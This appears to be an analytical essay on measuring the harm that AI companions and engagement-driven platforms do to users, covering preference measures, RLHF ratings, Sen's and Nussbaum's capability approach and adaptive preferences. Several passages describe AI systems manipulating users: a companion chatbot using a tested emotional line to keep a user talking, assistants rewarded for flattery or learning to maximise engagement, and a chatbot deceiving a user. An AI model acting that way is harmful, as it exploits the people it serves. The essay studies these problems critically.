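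Moreish content isn't always bad, since videos that grip people may also be better videos. If each item's value in the example rises with moreishness, from 2 towards 3, the user's benefit first grows from 10 to about 14.7 as sessions lengthen from 10 to about 12 items. The benefit then declines, reaching zero when sessions are longest, at nearly 30 items. A platform that optimised only for engagement would therefore make its content more moreish than is best for the user.

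The platform in this model aims to maximise users' welfare but goes wrong because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they prefer. Removing the profit motive would therefore not solve the problem.

Whether the moreish platform harms anyone depends on the baseline. Compared with life without the app, the user in the table never loses on average, because she correctly predicts how her sessions will go and stays away when they aren't worth it. She loses only compared with a better-designed app. A user who misjudges herself can end up worse off than without the app. If she believes that $p$ is 0.8 when it is 0.95, she opens the app expecting a benefit of 6 and loses 9 on average. Mistakes like this are plausible, since Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

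Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the user's actual ones. A defender of revealed preference can question this, because some people plan to read serious essays, watch comedy instead and have a better evening for it. The assumption settles Ben's case in favour of the eleven o'clock limit, but it takes for granted the point in dispute, which is whether his deliberate preferences are his actual ones.

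### Asking users what they want

Researchers can measure stated preferences by asking users what they want, instead of inferring it from their behavior. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how far stated and revealed preferences differ on Twitter, now called X. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

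People rated the tweets the algorithm chose 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, but 0.18 lower when comparing only political tweets. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24. Reading them made people angrier, but also slightly happier.

Milli and colleagues conclude that engagement ranking doesn't cater to stated preferences, but their results support a narrower claim. The algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed at showing people tweets they said they wanted, though not when the tweets were political. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, even though users in the study didn't say they wanted its tweets much more. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users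 in general, and each survey covered only about twenty tweets. Nobody asked them whether they wanted to spend less time on Twitter, which a person can want even if she approves of every tweet she reads.

The researchers also simulated a feed built from stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Tweets hostile to the reader's own side became less common, while tweets hostile to the other side stayed about as common.

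People answer differently when asked about a whole feed. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together an ideal news feed for an invented person. The participants valued accuracy and diversity, and built feeds of higher quality than one designed to maximise engagement. On their own feeds, the same people often engaged with low-quality posts although they said they wanted good information. The researchers had excluded volunteers who showed no such gap, so the study can't show how common it is. They asked about an invented person to reduce the temptation to give respectable answers, but this meant that participants were choosing what someone else should read.

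A longer conversation doesn't necessarily get closer to what people want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a standard feed with one based on an interview about their wishes, and preferred the interview feed 40% of the time and the standard feed 38% of the time. Strong reactions, both for and against, were more common with the interview feed than with a feed that people had specified by hand. The interview evidently helped to uncover wishes that some users' behaviour had hidden, but it made the feed worse for others.

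### What users would want if they knew more

Informed preference is meant to correct the user's mistakes while leaving her the authority on what is good for her. We start from what she wants now and ask what she would want if she had no false beliefs, knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Suppose Ben's AI companion says each night that it will miss him, and he doesn't know the company tested this line because it keeps people talking. If he knew, he might want to log off at ten. If so, a preferentist can say that staying on later harms him, without appealing to anyone else's idea of a good life.

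What a person would prefer if informed depends on which facts count as "relevant". Ben might decide to cut down if one researcher tells him how much sleep heavy users lose, but carry on if another reads him the conversations that comforted him after his father died, even though both tell him only true things. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that attempts to correct preferences always rely on outside standards, because a list of preferences contains no rule for what counts as full information. Including every fact would avoid the need to select, but no human being could hold every fact in mind, and it is unclear why the wishes of a vastly better-informed creature should settle what is good for Ben.

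Some of the information also comes only from experience. To know what a year without the chatbot would be like, a user has to live through one, and by the end her tastes may have changed. Comparing a year with the chatbot to a year without it requires someone who remembers both and whose judgement hasn't been changed by either.

Somebody also has to imagine what an informed user would want. Ben can try, but he would rely on his present beliefs, and his answer could depend on the hour of the night. A researcher may fill gaps in what she knows about him with her own values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the possibility that an AI system could infer what a person would want after thinking harder, and call alignment with such preferences a partial solution. With a companion app, the company would be using its own product to predict whether users would approve of that product, and its revenue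 would depend on the answer.

Researchers can partly test what people would prefer if they were better informed by giving them real information and observing what changes. When Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues told parents about the test results of students who had practised with AI, this raised support for a ban but hardly changed what the parents would pay. Such experiments still depend on which facts someone chooses to present, but they let researchers observe how people respond to information instead of having to imagine it.

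### Training assistants on ratings

Developers build a preference measure into AI assistants when they train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict these choices. In the usual form, the probability that a rater picks answer $A$ over answer $B$ is

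$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If 60% of raters pick a direct answer and 40% pick one with caveats, the direct answer scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers with high scores.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, trace this method to the economic theory of revealed preference. They read 94 much-cited papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They built their sample by starting with four well-known papers, three of them about language assistants, and adding later papers that cited those, so their findings describe one line of research.

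The ratings probably don't capture even users' preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge an answer by the standards for that kind of answer, such as how well it follows instructions, rather than by whether it is good for the user overall. The raters are often paid annotators who will never use the product in their own lives, and they may reward flattery. They also see only one exchange at a time, so every reply Ana received could deserve the top score even as her friendships lapsed.

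*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) instead blames averaging, which serves a typical user who may not exist. In the example with the caveats, training pushes the assistant towards directness for everyone, including the 40% who wanted something else. Gârbacea's remedy is to pay more attention to preferences, by having the assistant learn what each user wants and keep adjusting. This avoids the problem with averages, but Gârbacea lists engagement among the signals the assistant could learn from, along with users' ratings and corrections. An assistant that learned preferences from engagement could find out exactly how to keep each user coming back. Gârbacea acknowledges the risk of psychological manipulation and would keep universal safety limits that no user's preferences can override. Those limits then need a justification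 other than the preferences of the user they restrain.

Training no longer relies on ratings alone. Anthropic also trains its assistant, Claude, using a long written account of how Claude should think and behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the content of this account "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s constitution*, describe a chance to help AI systems "embody the best in humanity", which is an ideal of character rather than a measure of what users like. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, is more closely tied to preferences, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* links revisions since 2024 to what the company has learned about preferences.

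A developer can use a document of this kind to set a criterion that ratings cannot express. For example, the assistant should encourage only the reliance a user would endorse on reflection, which is an informed preference. Under this criterion, an assistant would have grounds to suggest at eleven that Ben go to bed, even if he would rate the suggestion poorly. The developer must still decide what reflection involves and what the user would conclude from it.

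### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences can be relied on this heavily, however they are collected. They argue against the idea that AI systems should satisfy preferences, but their objections also apply to a measure of harm that relies on the same utility functions.

People's preferences are often incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between the two without finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, adding a small bonus to one would make her prefer it, but it may well not. Experiments have found such gaps in real people's preferences. Where there is a gap, the gamble method doesn't give a single number. The user from the earlier example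 might clearly prefer life with the chatbot to any gamble with less than a 50% chance of the best outcome, clearly prefer the gamble when the chance is more than 80%, and have no preference in between.

A preferentist can accept this and use a range. Life with the chatbot then has a utility between 0.5 and 0.8, and her old life has a utility of 1, so losing it harmed her by between 0.2 and 0.5. She was harmed, though it's uncertain how much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend ranges as one way to represent incomplete preferences. But this reply works only if the utility of her old life is outside the range. If she can't say whether her new life is better or worse than her old one, the measure can't determine whether she was harmed.

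Gaps like these can arise because the values at stake share no common scale. A user can trade price against quality when she buys groceries, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single score is reasonable for such narrow tasks. It is harder to say how many convenient evenings make up for a lost friendship. People's weekly decisions to go out or stay in need not reveal a rate of exchange between the two, as a preferentist would claim, because people have to choose even when they haven't weighed one against the other, as Ben may do when he stays in on Friday.

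The most serious objection is that people construct preferences from reasons, and a ranking records only the result. Suppose two users both prefer the chatbot to their friends, one because she finds her friends dull and the other because she wrongly believes they are tired of her. A measure based on rankings assigns them the same welfare, although only the second has lost something through a mistake. Edelman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, make the same point about someone who puts career before relationships, whose ranking is the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure.

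Informed preference deals with the false belief, since the second user would change her mind if she knew what her friends thought. Social pressure is harder to handle, because a person can know all about the pressure she grew up under and still want what it led her to want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore distinguish learning from genuine changes in what people value, which leave their preferences no better informed than before. The preferentist's last reply is to ask whose wishes should settle what is good for the user if her own informed wishes don't.

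Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preference satisfaction with standards of good assistance that the people affected would agree on. A good assistant would respect a user's values, help her make informed choices and admit when two options can't be compared. These standards describe how a system should treat people, so a court could use them to find that a companion app had behaved badly. The court would still need a measure of welfare to determine how much worse off the user was.

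### Ana's preferences

Judged by revealed preference, the chatbot has not harmed Ana. She opens it every day and has done nothing to get her friends back, and she uses it for 14 hours a week, the same as Ben. The two-selves model allows for some doubt about what her hours show, but it can also measure her loss as a gain. In the table, moreishness of 0.8 gave the deliberate self a benefit of 6 when her time elsewhere was worth 1 per item. If the value of that time falls to 0.5 because her friends have gone, the benefit rises to 13, even though the chatbot hasn't improved.

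Her stated preferences today lead to the same conclusion, since she rates the chatbot 9 out of 10 and says she no longer misses anyone. But if someone had asked her before she started whether she would give up weekly evenings with friends for this, she might have said no. Both answers can be sincere, so a preference measure needs a rule about which date counts. The chatbot has harmed her if the earlier answer counts, but it may have done her good if only the present one does.

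Informed preference may not settle the question, because Ana has no obvious false belief to correct. She knows how often she used to see her friends and how often she sees them now. If she has forgotten how much those evenings meant to her, a reminder might make her want them again. But if her wishes have adapted to seeing her friends less, or if the chatbot has changed them, she could hear every fact about her situation and still say she is content.

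## Capabilities: what users are able to do and be

A capability measure counts what a user is able to do and be, so the chatbot may have harmed Ana even if she is content. The economist Amartya Sen developed capability measures in the 1980s as an alternative to judging people's lives by their goods or their satisfaction. *Development as Freedom* (Sen, 2000) opens with a conversation from a Sanskrit text of around the eighth century BC. Maitreyee asks her husband whether owning the whole earth, full of wealth, would make her immortal, and he answers that she would only live as rich people do. Sen thinks economists should value wealth as Maitreyee does, for what it can help people achieve.

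### From goods and satisfaction to functionings

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, compares two poor people. One has a higher income and eats more, but he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, so he is more undernourished. Nobody would say that he has the higher standard of living, even though he has more goods. Sen gives a similar example from British history. Death rates fell steadily between 1780 and 1820, although measures of working-class wealth hardly rose. Over the next twenty years, wealth seems to have risen a little, but death rates began to rise.

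The goods a person needs also depend on how other people live. Sen's examples include visiting friends and keeping track of what others are talking about, both of which cost more in a society where most people have cars and televisions. This helps explain the product market traps that Bursztyn and colleagues found. Once most students are on TikTok, a student needs an account to follow their conversations, so she needs one more product to do only what students could already do before TikTok existed.

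Sen also rejects the usual interpretations of utility as pleasure, fulfilled desires or choice. Someone can learn to be happy without something she still values, so her happiness doesn't show what she values. Desire is more closely linked to valuing, but people generally desire things because they value them, so it would be odd to explain value by desire. People can also choose things for the sake of others, as the father did when he gave up his evening to help with homework. Sen still counts happiness as one of the things that make a life go well, and treats desires and choices as imperfect evidence of what people value.

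He concludes that a standard of living consists of functionings and capabilities. The difference matters because two people can do the same things with very different freedom to do otherwise. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, give the standard example of a person who fasts and a person who starves. Both go without food, but only the one who fasts could eat. *Entitlements and Capabilities* (2021) points out that we can tell the two apart by looking at the ability to be well nourished instead of at nourishment itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* says that an evaluation should still include what people achieve, along with what they are free to achieve.

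Ana and Ben both see their friends once a month, but only Ben could go back to weekly evenings if he wanted to. He is like the person who fasts and Ana is like the person who starves, although she doesn't feel that she is missing anything.

### Conversion factors

People differ in what they can do with the same resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* treats these differences as a central reason for looking beyond goods and resources. They arise from conversion factors, which Ratti and Graves divide into personal (such as metabolism or the ability to read), social (such as norms about what girls may do) and environmental (such as climate). A bicycle greatly extends what someone in the Netherlands can do, because the country has cycle paths, but it is of little use in a desert.

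The same AI system can also expand what one user is able to do and not another, depending on their circumstances. A chatbot that explains algebra may make a career possible for a student who reads well and has a quiet room, but do nothing for a classmate who has neither. A companion chatbot might help a shy man rehearse conversations that he then has with colleagues, while a man who works alone at night has no colleagues around to talk to. Average hours of use or average ratings would hide these differences, so evaluators need to assess harm separately for different users and circumstances.

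### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen left open which capabilities count and how much each one matters, describing his approach as defining a class of theories of value without selecting one. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) lists the ten central capabilities proposed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Three concern the body: life, health and bodily integrity. Three concern the mind: the use of one's senses, imagination and thought; emotions; and practical reason, the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and plan for it. The other four are affiliation (relationships with other people), a relationship with other species, play, and control over one's surroundings.

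Nussbaum holds that every person has a claim to a minimum level of each capability, because a life without it falls short of human dignity. In her view, a surplus of one capability doesn't make up for a shortfall in another, so excellent health doesn't compensate for having no friends. Her list also excludes some abilities. Ratti and Graves give the example of becoming a hitman, which no government should help a person do. Who should decide what goes on the list is a separate question.

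Ana's loss of weekly evenings counts under Sen's version if those evenings were valuable, however many friends she has left. It counts under a strict threshold version only if monthly contact is below the minimum for affiliation. Ratti and Graves note that it isn't clear where Nussbaum's threshold lies. A threshold identifies severe deprivation, but most users of a leisure product start well above it and could lose a great deal before reaching it.

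### The formal model

London, a philosopher, and Heidari, a computer scientist, turned these ideas into a model for AI systems. They took the notation from Sen's book *Commodities and Capabilities* and added a term for social conditions. For one person, the model contains:

- $x$, the resources she has, including money, information and any AI system she can get hold of, chosen from the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all the bundles of resources within her reach;
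- $c$, her personal characteristics, such as eyesight or a knowledge of English;
- $s$, the conditions of her society, such as its roads and social norms;
- $f$, a pattern of use, meaning one way of using her resources, chosen from the set $F$ of all the patterns open to her;
- $b = f(x; s, c)$, the functionings that result.

The set of all the functionings within her reach is

$$Q = \{\, b : b = f(x; s, c) \text{ for some } f \in F \text{ and some } x \in \mathcal{X} \,\}.$$

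Each $b$ in this set lists everything she would do and be in one way of living. London and Heidari use the example of an older woman who likes to read. She can read books of her choice if the local library has them ($x$), she can see and knows the language ($c$), the town has a library she may use ($s$), and she goes there and borrows them ($f$). If her eyesight fails, no $b$ in $Q$ includes reading. An assistant that reads aloud could restore much of what reading gave her by adding to $x$ what she has lost from $c$.

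At any one moment, she can choose $f$ and $x$ but cannot change $c$ or $s$. Over longer periods her actions change $c$ and $s$ too, as when a student learns to speak a language by practising it. London and Heidari mention this but model only the time of the interaction. A companion chatbot would probably do most of its damage slowly, because no single evening with it ends a friendship. Ana's friends got used to her absence and made other plans, which changed $s$. If she has also lost the habit of talking to people, $c$ has changed too. We therefore have to compare her present set with the one she would have had by now without the chatbot.

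| Way of living | Both, without the chatbot | Ben now | Ana now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends weekly, no chatbot | Within reach | Within reach | Out of reach |
| Friends weekly, chatbot occasionally | Out of reach | Within reach | Out of reach |
| Friends monthly, no chatbot | Within reach | Within reach | Within reach |
| Friends monthly, chatbot 14 hours a week | Out of reach | Chosen | Chosen |

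Ana and Ben both chose the option in the last row, and a measure based on behaviour records only that choice. But the chatbot added two ways of living to Ben's set and removed none, while it added one to Ana's set and removed the one she used to choose.

### Two definitions of harm

London and Heidari define only when an interaction is permissible, but their model supports two definitions of harm. Under the first, a system harms a user if it takes away a valuable option, meaning that under the baseline she could have lived in some valuable way that she now can't match. This can be a harm even if she wouldn't have chosen that option this month. Under the second, a system harms a user if it pushes her below a threshold, meaning that she could otherwise have had the minimum of every basic capability and now can't.

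London and Heidari's two conditions for permissible interactions correspond closely to these definitions. To state the conditions, we need two ways of evaluating a life. For a way of living $b$, let $r(b)$ list the level of each basic capability it provides, and let $\theta$ list the minimum levels. The options that meet every minimum form the set $Q^*$, which they call the person's real freedom. Let $v(b)$ list scores for how well $b$ serves each of the person's own considered goals. Her maximal lives, $M(Q, v)$, are the options for which no other available option does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

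With a prime for the situation after the interaction, the conditions are:

$$\text{Floor:} \quad \text{if } Q^* \neq \emptyset, \text{ then } Q^{*\prime} \neq \emptyset$$

$$\text{Life plans:} \quad \text{for every } b \in M(Q, v) \text{ there is a } b' \in Q' \text{ with } v(b') \succeq v(b)$$

The floor condition requires an AI system to leave the user at least one way of living that meets every minimum. The life-plan condition requires that for each of the best options she had, she still has one that serves all her goals at least as well. A system that breaches either condition has treated her impermissibly.

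The floor condition is very weak, because an app could remove all but one of a user's decent ways of living and still meet it. London and Heidari defend this by saying that the floor is only a social minimum and that the life-plan condition deals with other losses. But that condition is extremely strict for anyone with more than one goal. Suppose Ana's considered goals are friendship and relaxation. Weekly evenings with friends gave her more friendship than anything now within her reach, so the chatbot breaches the condition, however relaxing it is. A route planner that saved a woman hours every week would also breach it if it slightly reduced her ability to find her own way and she valued that ability. The condition detects her loss, but it is less convincing as a test of permissibility, because people often accept a small loss for a large gain.

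Ana's result also depends on which values go into $v$. London and Heidari distinguish a person's considered values, $v$, from her everyday preferences, $u$. They count an important choice that follows $u$ but conflicts with $v$ as a breakdown in her agency. When Ana says she doesn't miss her friends, she might be expressing an everyday preference or a considered value. If she has really stopped valuing friendship, $v$ now contains only relaxation, and the chatbot passes the life-plan condition. London and Heidari hold $v$ fixed and leave changing values to later work, so the life-plan condition has the same problem as preference measures, in that the result depends on which date's values are used. The floor condition doesn't have this problem, because $r$ doesn't depend on what Ana wants.

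### When a system benefits its users

Almost any product adds something to $Q$. London and Heidari give the example of a smart speaker that lets people play music without reaching for their phones. They call this a weak benefit, because for most users it serves no important goal. They describe two kinds of meaningful benefit, either of which is sufficient:

- The system improves the user's real freedom. It leaves her basic capabilities at least as well served as before and improves at least one of them, above all by lifting her over a threshold. An AI system that finds people in collapsed buildings after an earthquake does this.
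- The system advances her life plans. It preserves or matches every one of her best options and improves on at least one. A chatbot that helps the owner of a small shop build a website does this if the success of her business is one of her goals.

A system can pass the test for real freedom and still be impermissible. For example, a monitor might make an elderly man safer without lowering any other basic capability, but take away the privacy that his idea of a good life depends on.

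London and Heidari also argue that people create a high-stakes situation when they come to rely on an AI system for something important, because faults in the system then threaten their freedom or their plans. A companion app's shutdown could take away much of what a user is able to do if the app has become his main source of company, but it can do little damage if he only opens the app out of curiosity. The more he benefits from the app, the more exposed he is to this harm, and neither a rating nor a price measures that exposure.

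### Paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination

London and Heidari use the model to explain five ways of mistreating people, all of which can involve AI systems. In each case, another party gets the user to live the way that party prefers.

| Wrong | What the other party does | Example | How it breaches the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Restricts her options for her own good, without sufficient justification | A son has a device monitor his mother, who values privacy above safety | Removes a life she values; breaches the floor if it takes away a basic capability such as control of her body |
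| Coercion | Threatens to make her worse off unless she complies | A job site that applicants can't avoid demands private data | Makes her best options unavailable or costly; serious threats often concern health or safety, and so the floor |
| Deception | Hides her options or misrepresents their value | A chatbot passes for a sentient being, and she acts on its bad advice | Keeps her from options that serve her goals; breaches the floor if it undermines, for example, practical reason |
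| Exploitation | Steers her for someone else's material gain | A platform profits from use that damages her health | Often works by coercion or deception; unfair treatment can also breach the minimum for affiliation |
| Domination | Has enough power to make her serve its goals, whatever her own are | A platform's owner selects political news to change users' views | Replaces her goals with the owner's; breaches the floor if basic capabilities are at stake |

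London and Heidari treat unjustified paternalism and exploitation as forms of domination, with coercion and deception as common means to both. They also say that all five are independent wrongs, and that the model explains what makes them wrong in many cases, but not all. If a chatbot lies to Ben about something trivial, he loses neither a valued option nor a basic capability, so the lie breaches neither condition. The lie may still be a process harm, which a measure of capabilities alone doesn't capture.

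Exploitation is hard to fit into London and Heidari's model. Someone may freely accept an unfair offer that leaves her better off than no offer would. She has lost no option, so London and Heidari follow Nussbaum in counting fair treatment as part of the minimum for affiliation. But if every unfair bargain pushes a person below that minimum, the threshold no longer marks severe deprivation. It would be simpler to say that a system can treat a user unfairly without making her worse off than the baseline.

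Paternalism can also be justified. London and Heidari adapt an example in which a woman absorbed in conversation on a subway platform steps onto a downtown train when she means to go uptown, and her friend pulls her off. The friend knows where she wants to go and knows she hasn't noticed her mistake. The friend also has no time to tell her, and uses no more force than the mistake warrants. London and Heidari require all four conditions to justify overriding a competent adult's choice.

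A companion chatbot would seldom meet these requirements. If it is late and Ben should sleep, the chatbot can tell him so. But Ben may ask the chatbot at noon to close at eleven that night. London and Heidari accept software that a person installs to stop himself from sending messages when drunk, because he chose the restriction and it is limited in time and scope. By that standard, Ben's request at noon has more authority than his wish at eleven to lift the limit, provided the request reflects his considered values.

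### What other applications add

Ratti and Graves focus more on how developers can use the approach than on defining benefit. They start from the purpose of an AI tool and ask which central capabilities the tool affects. A program that predicts the course of an illness affects health, and one that helps decide who gets a mortgage affects control over one's environment. They then examine the conversion factors that determine whether people can benefit. They apply the approach mainly to audits of medical AI. For a companion app, an auditor would begin with affiliation and ask whether users have people to turn to besides the app.

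They also raise a difficulty that the formal model leaves out. Technology can change how people understand a capability, as social media have changed ideas about friendship. If a society came to regard a daily chat with a machine as company, an auditor who relied on current opinion would find no loss of affiliation in Ana's case. To find one, the auditor would have to defend an older idea of friendship against the views of the people the audit was meant to protect.

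Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, separates work that judges an AI system's outputs and goals by outside standards from work that builds ethical commitments into its data, training and models. His example of outside standards is a 2019 United Nations roadmap that assesses AI by existing development goals and human rights. London and Heidari's conditions can also serve as outside standards, though they hope designers will also apply them before a product exists.

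Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, apply Sen's ideas to platforms. They reject time spent viewing as a measure of what is good for users, and they think satisfaction surveys are little better, because people with few options may report being content. They propose asking instead what users are able to do on and off the platform. They call endless scrolling "an unfreedom in itself", because personalisation keeps narrowing what a person sees and large platforms make it hard to go elsewhere.

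The claim about scrolling goes too far if it means that everyone who scrolls has lost an option. A man who could close the app and ring a friend still has that option, even if he never chooses it. He has lost it only if he can't stop, or if his friends no longer answer. The claim about leaving the platform has better support, because the students in the TikTok study demanded money to quit alone. Sgarro and Ramachandran draw attention to the activities that scrolling displaces, which a company can't see in its own usage data. They recommend the approach mainly for online public spaces, where they think people have a stronger right to decide how they interact than they do with ordinary products.

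*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) defines the value of an AI system as the difference it makes to the lasting capabilities of people and communities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The theory starts from a future economy in which AI systems do much of the cognitive work and prices are a poor guide to what benefits people. Under its seven commitments, value must be counterfactual, have several dimensions, consist in capabilities, preserve people's agency, depend on who gains and loses, last over time, and respect limits that no gain can offset.

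For harm to users, Ruan's most useful additions are an explicit baseline, attention to lasting effects and her treatment of agency. She counts the ability to refuse, leave and revise one's goals as part of value, and she denies that satisfying an induced preference is the same as flourishing. She also lets gains offset losses above the floors, which London and Heidari's life-plan condition does not allow. Under Ruan's theory, a large gain in relaxation could in principle make up for Ana's lost evenings if her social life stayed above its floor. But Ruan deliberately gives no formula, and nobody has calibrated the theory with data, so two evaluators could apply it to Ana and reach opposite conclusions.

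### Ranking sets of options

A capability measure often doesn't rank every pair of lives. If one life is better than another in some valued respect and worse in none, it is better overall, and no weights are needed. If it is better in one respect and worse in another, someone has to judge how much each matters. When people can't agree on exact weights, Sen recommends agreeing on a range.

Suppose that Ana's old life scores 0.8 for friendship and 0.4 for relaxation, while her present life scores 0.3 and 0.7. If friendship has weight $w$ and relaxation has weight $1-w$, her old life scores $0.4 + 0.4w$ and her present one $0.7 - 0.4w$. The old life is better whenever $w$ is above 0.375. People who would put the weight anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 can therefore agree that she is worse off. If their weights range more widely, say from 0.2 to 0.8, the two lives can't be ranked. Sen accepts this,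 and asks why we must "reject being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong".

This reply works for comparing two lives, but a capability measure must compare sets of them. Counting the options would be absurd, because a company could then make up for the loss of a friend by offering a hundred new chatbot voices. Judging a set by its best option fails to distinguish fasting from starving when the person has already chosen that option. If Ben's present life is his best one, then under this rule, losing the chance of weekly evenings would not harm him. London and Heidari refuse to define freedom directly on $Q$, citing economist Robert Sugden's article on the impossibility of measuring opportunity. They look at basic minimums and maximal lives instead, which deals with trivial options but does not measure the amount of harm, so a court setting compensation would still need weights.

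More options can also make a person worse off. Someone who can send messages when drunk may do so and regret it, and a companion that is available all night may make it harder to sleep. A defender of the capability approach can reply that such options add nothing to the maximal lives and may make better ones unavailable. If Ben can't stop talking at eleven, sleeping by midnight isn't in his capability set, whatever the app's settings allow. This reply is good in principle, but it depends on distinguishing users who can't stop from those who don't want to.

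### Capabilities that nobody wants

Some lost capabilities don't seem to matter. A driver who has used a route planner for ten years may no longer be able to read a paper map, and may never have wanted to read one. It would be strange to say the planner harmed her just because her capability set is smaller. Critics of the capability view can argue that Ana's case is no different, because she doesn't want her old evenings back.

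One test of whether losing an option harms a user is whether she would take it up if she had it. ODI's summary of Sen's work lists what people would choose, given the choice, as one of the things an assessment should consider. The driver would probably leave a map in the glove compartment even if she could read it. Ana might go out if her friends invited her, even though she says she doesn't miss them. If she would decline, then by this test she has not been harmed.

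London and Heidari offer a stronger argument, that people have an interest in being able to revise their plans as well as carry out their current ones. Friendship matters to a very wide range of plans, so a person who can no longer form friendships has lost something even if her current plan doesn't require them. Map-reading matters to few plans and is easy to relearn. On this argument, how serious it is to lose a capability depends on how many reasonable lives require it and how hard it is to recover. Ana's loss would be small if she could make new friends within a month, but serious if it would take her years, even while she is content. Her contentment might also result from having fewer options, which is another reason not to rely on it.

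### Whether the measure licenses paternalism

Sen argues that ignoring someone's happiness, desires or choices isn't yet paternalism, because her own judgement of her life may differ from all of them. An evaluator can therefore count Ana's loss as harm, despite her own report, without necessarily treating her as a child. We should ask Ana how she rates a life with weekly company against the one she has, which is a different question from whether she misses anyone. If she says her old life was better but she has got used to the new one, an evaluator who finds harm agrees with her. The evaluator overrules her only if she considers her life no worse.

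A policy that protects capabilities also leaves people free not to use them. A regulator could bar companion apps from discouraging time with friends, without requiring anyone to see a friend. Such a rule would be much less intrusive than setting targets for how often people should go out. London and Heidari accept that people may choose to live below a threshold, for example by working very long hours at a job they love, as long as they could do otherwise.

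The reply is weaker when people give up the options themselves. Someone who emigrates or enters a monastery gives up many other lives she could have led, and we don't usually say that the airline or the abbot harmed her. Ana also made her own decisions, each about how to spend a single evening. The difference may be that an emigrant knows what she is leaving, whereas Ana never decided to let her friendships lapse and may not have foreseen it. If she had foreseen the loss and accepted it, the case for calling it harm would be much weaker. A regulator who still wanted to keep her options open would have to restrict what she could do with the chatbot now to protect options she might want later.

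### Resources as a substitute

Resources are easier to verify than capabilities. An inspector can check whether an app has a time limit or lets users export their conversations, but she can't directly inspect everything a user is able to do and be. London and Heidari say their model isn't currently intended for automatic compliance checks, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if someone tried to use it that way. Surveys and skill tests might detect some losses of capability, but they have problems too.

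The economist A. C. Pigou faced a similar choice when he described a national minimum standard of living. He listed housing, medical care, education, food and leisure, all of which officials can count. Sen accepts such lists as a practical guide, as long as nobody mistakes the goods for the life they support. Similarly, a regulator could reasonably require chatbots to have an off switch and a time limit, and then check how different groups of users fare with them. A time limit may be enough for Ben, but it would do little for Ana, who would still have nobody to see if she switched the chatbot off.

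## Adaptive preferences: when people want less because they have less

Ana says she no longer misses her weekly evenings with friends. If she stopped missing them because she could no longer have them, her contentment is poor evidence that she has lost nothing. Philosophers call such a preference adaptive, because it has adjusted to the person's poor options. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), asked why the satisfaction of people's wants should be the criterion of justice when those wants may come from a process that "preempts the choice". His title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare is preference satisfaction, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't reach them.

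The argument against preference satisfaction as the measure of welfare has three steps:

1. People's preferences adjust to the options they believe they have.
2. Someone whose preferences have adjusted can have everything she wants and still be deprived.
3. So the satisfaction of people's preferences can't be the measure of how well off they are.

To see how the measure goes wrong, suppose we score Ana's social life by dividing the number of evenings out she has each month by the number she wants. She used to want four and have four, so her score was 100%. When she had only one but still wanted four, it fell to 25%. Now that she wants only one, it is 100% again, although she still has only one evening out and hasn't regained any friends.

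### Elster, Sen and Nussbaum

Elster defines adaptive preferences by the process that produces them. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them, not because of their taste, and he doesn't notice the change. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person recognises her limits and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them, like a runner with a ruined knee who sets out to enjoy swimming. People whose preferences adapt also tend to disparage what they can't have more than they need to. Elster's definition does not depend on whether the person is badly off.

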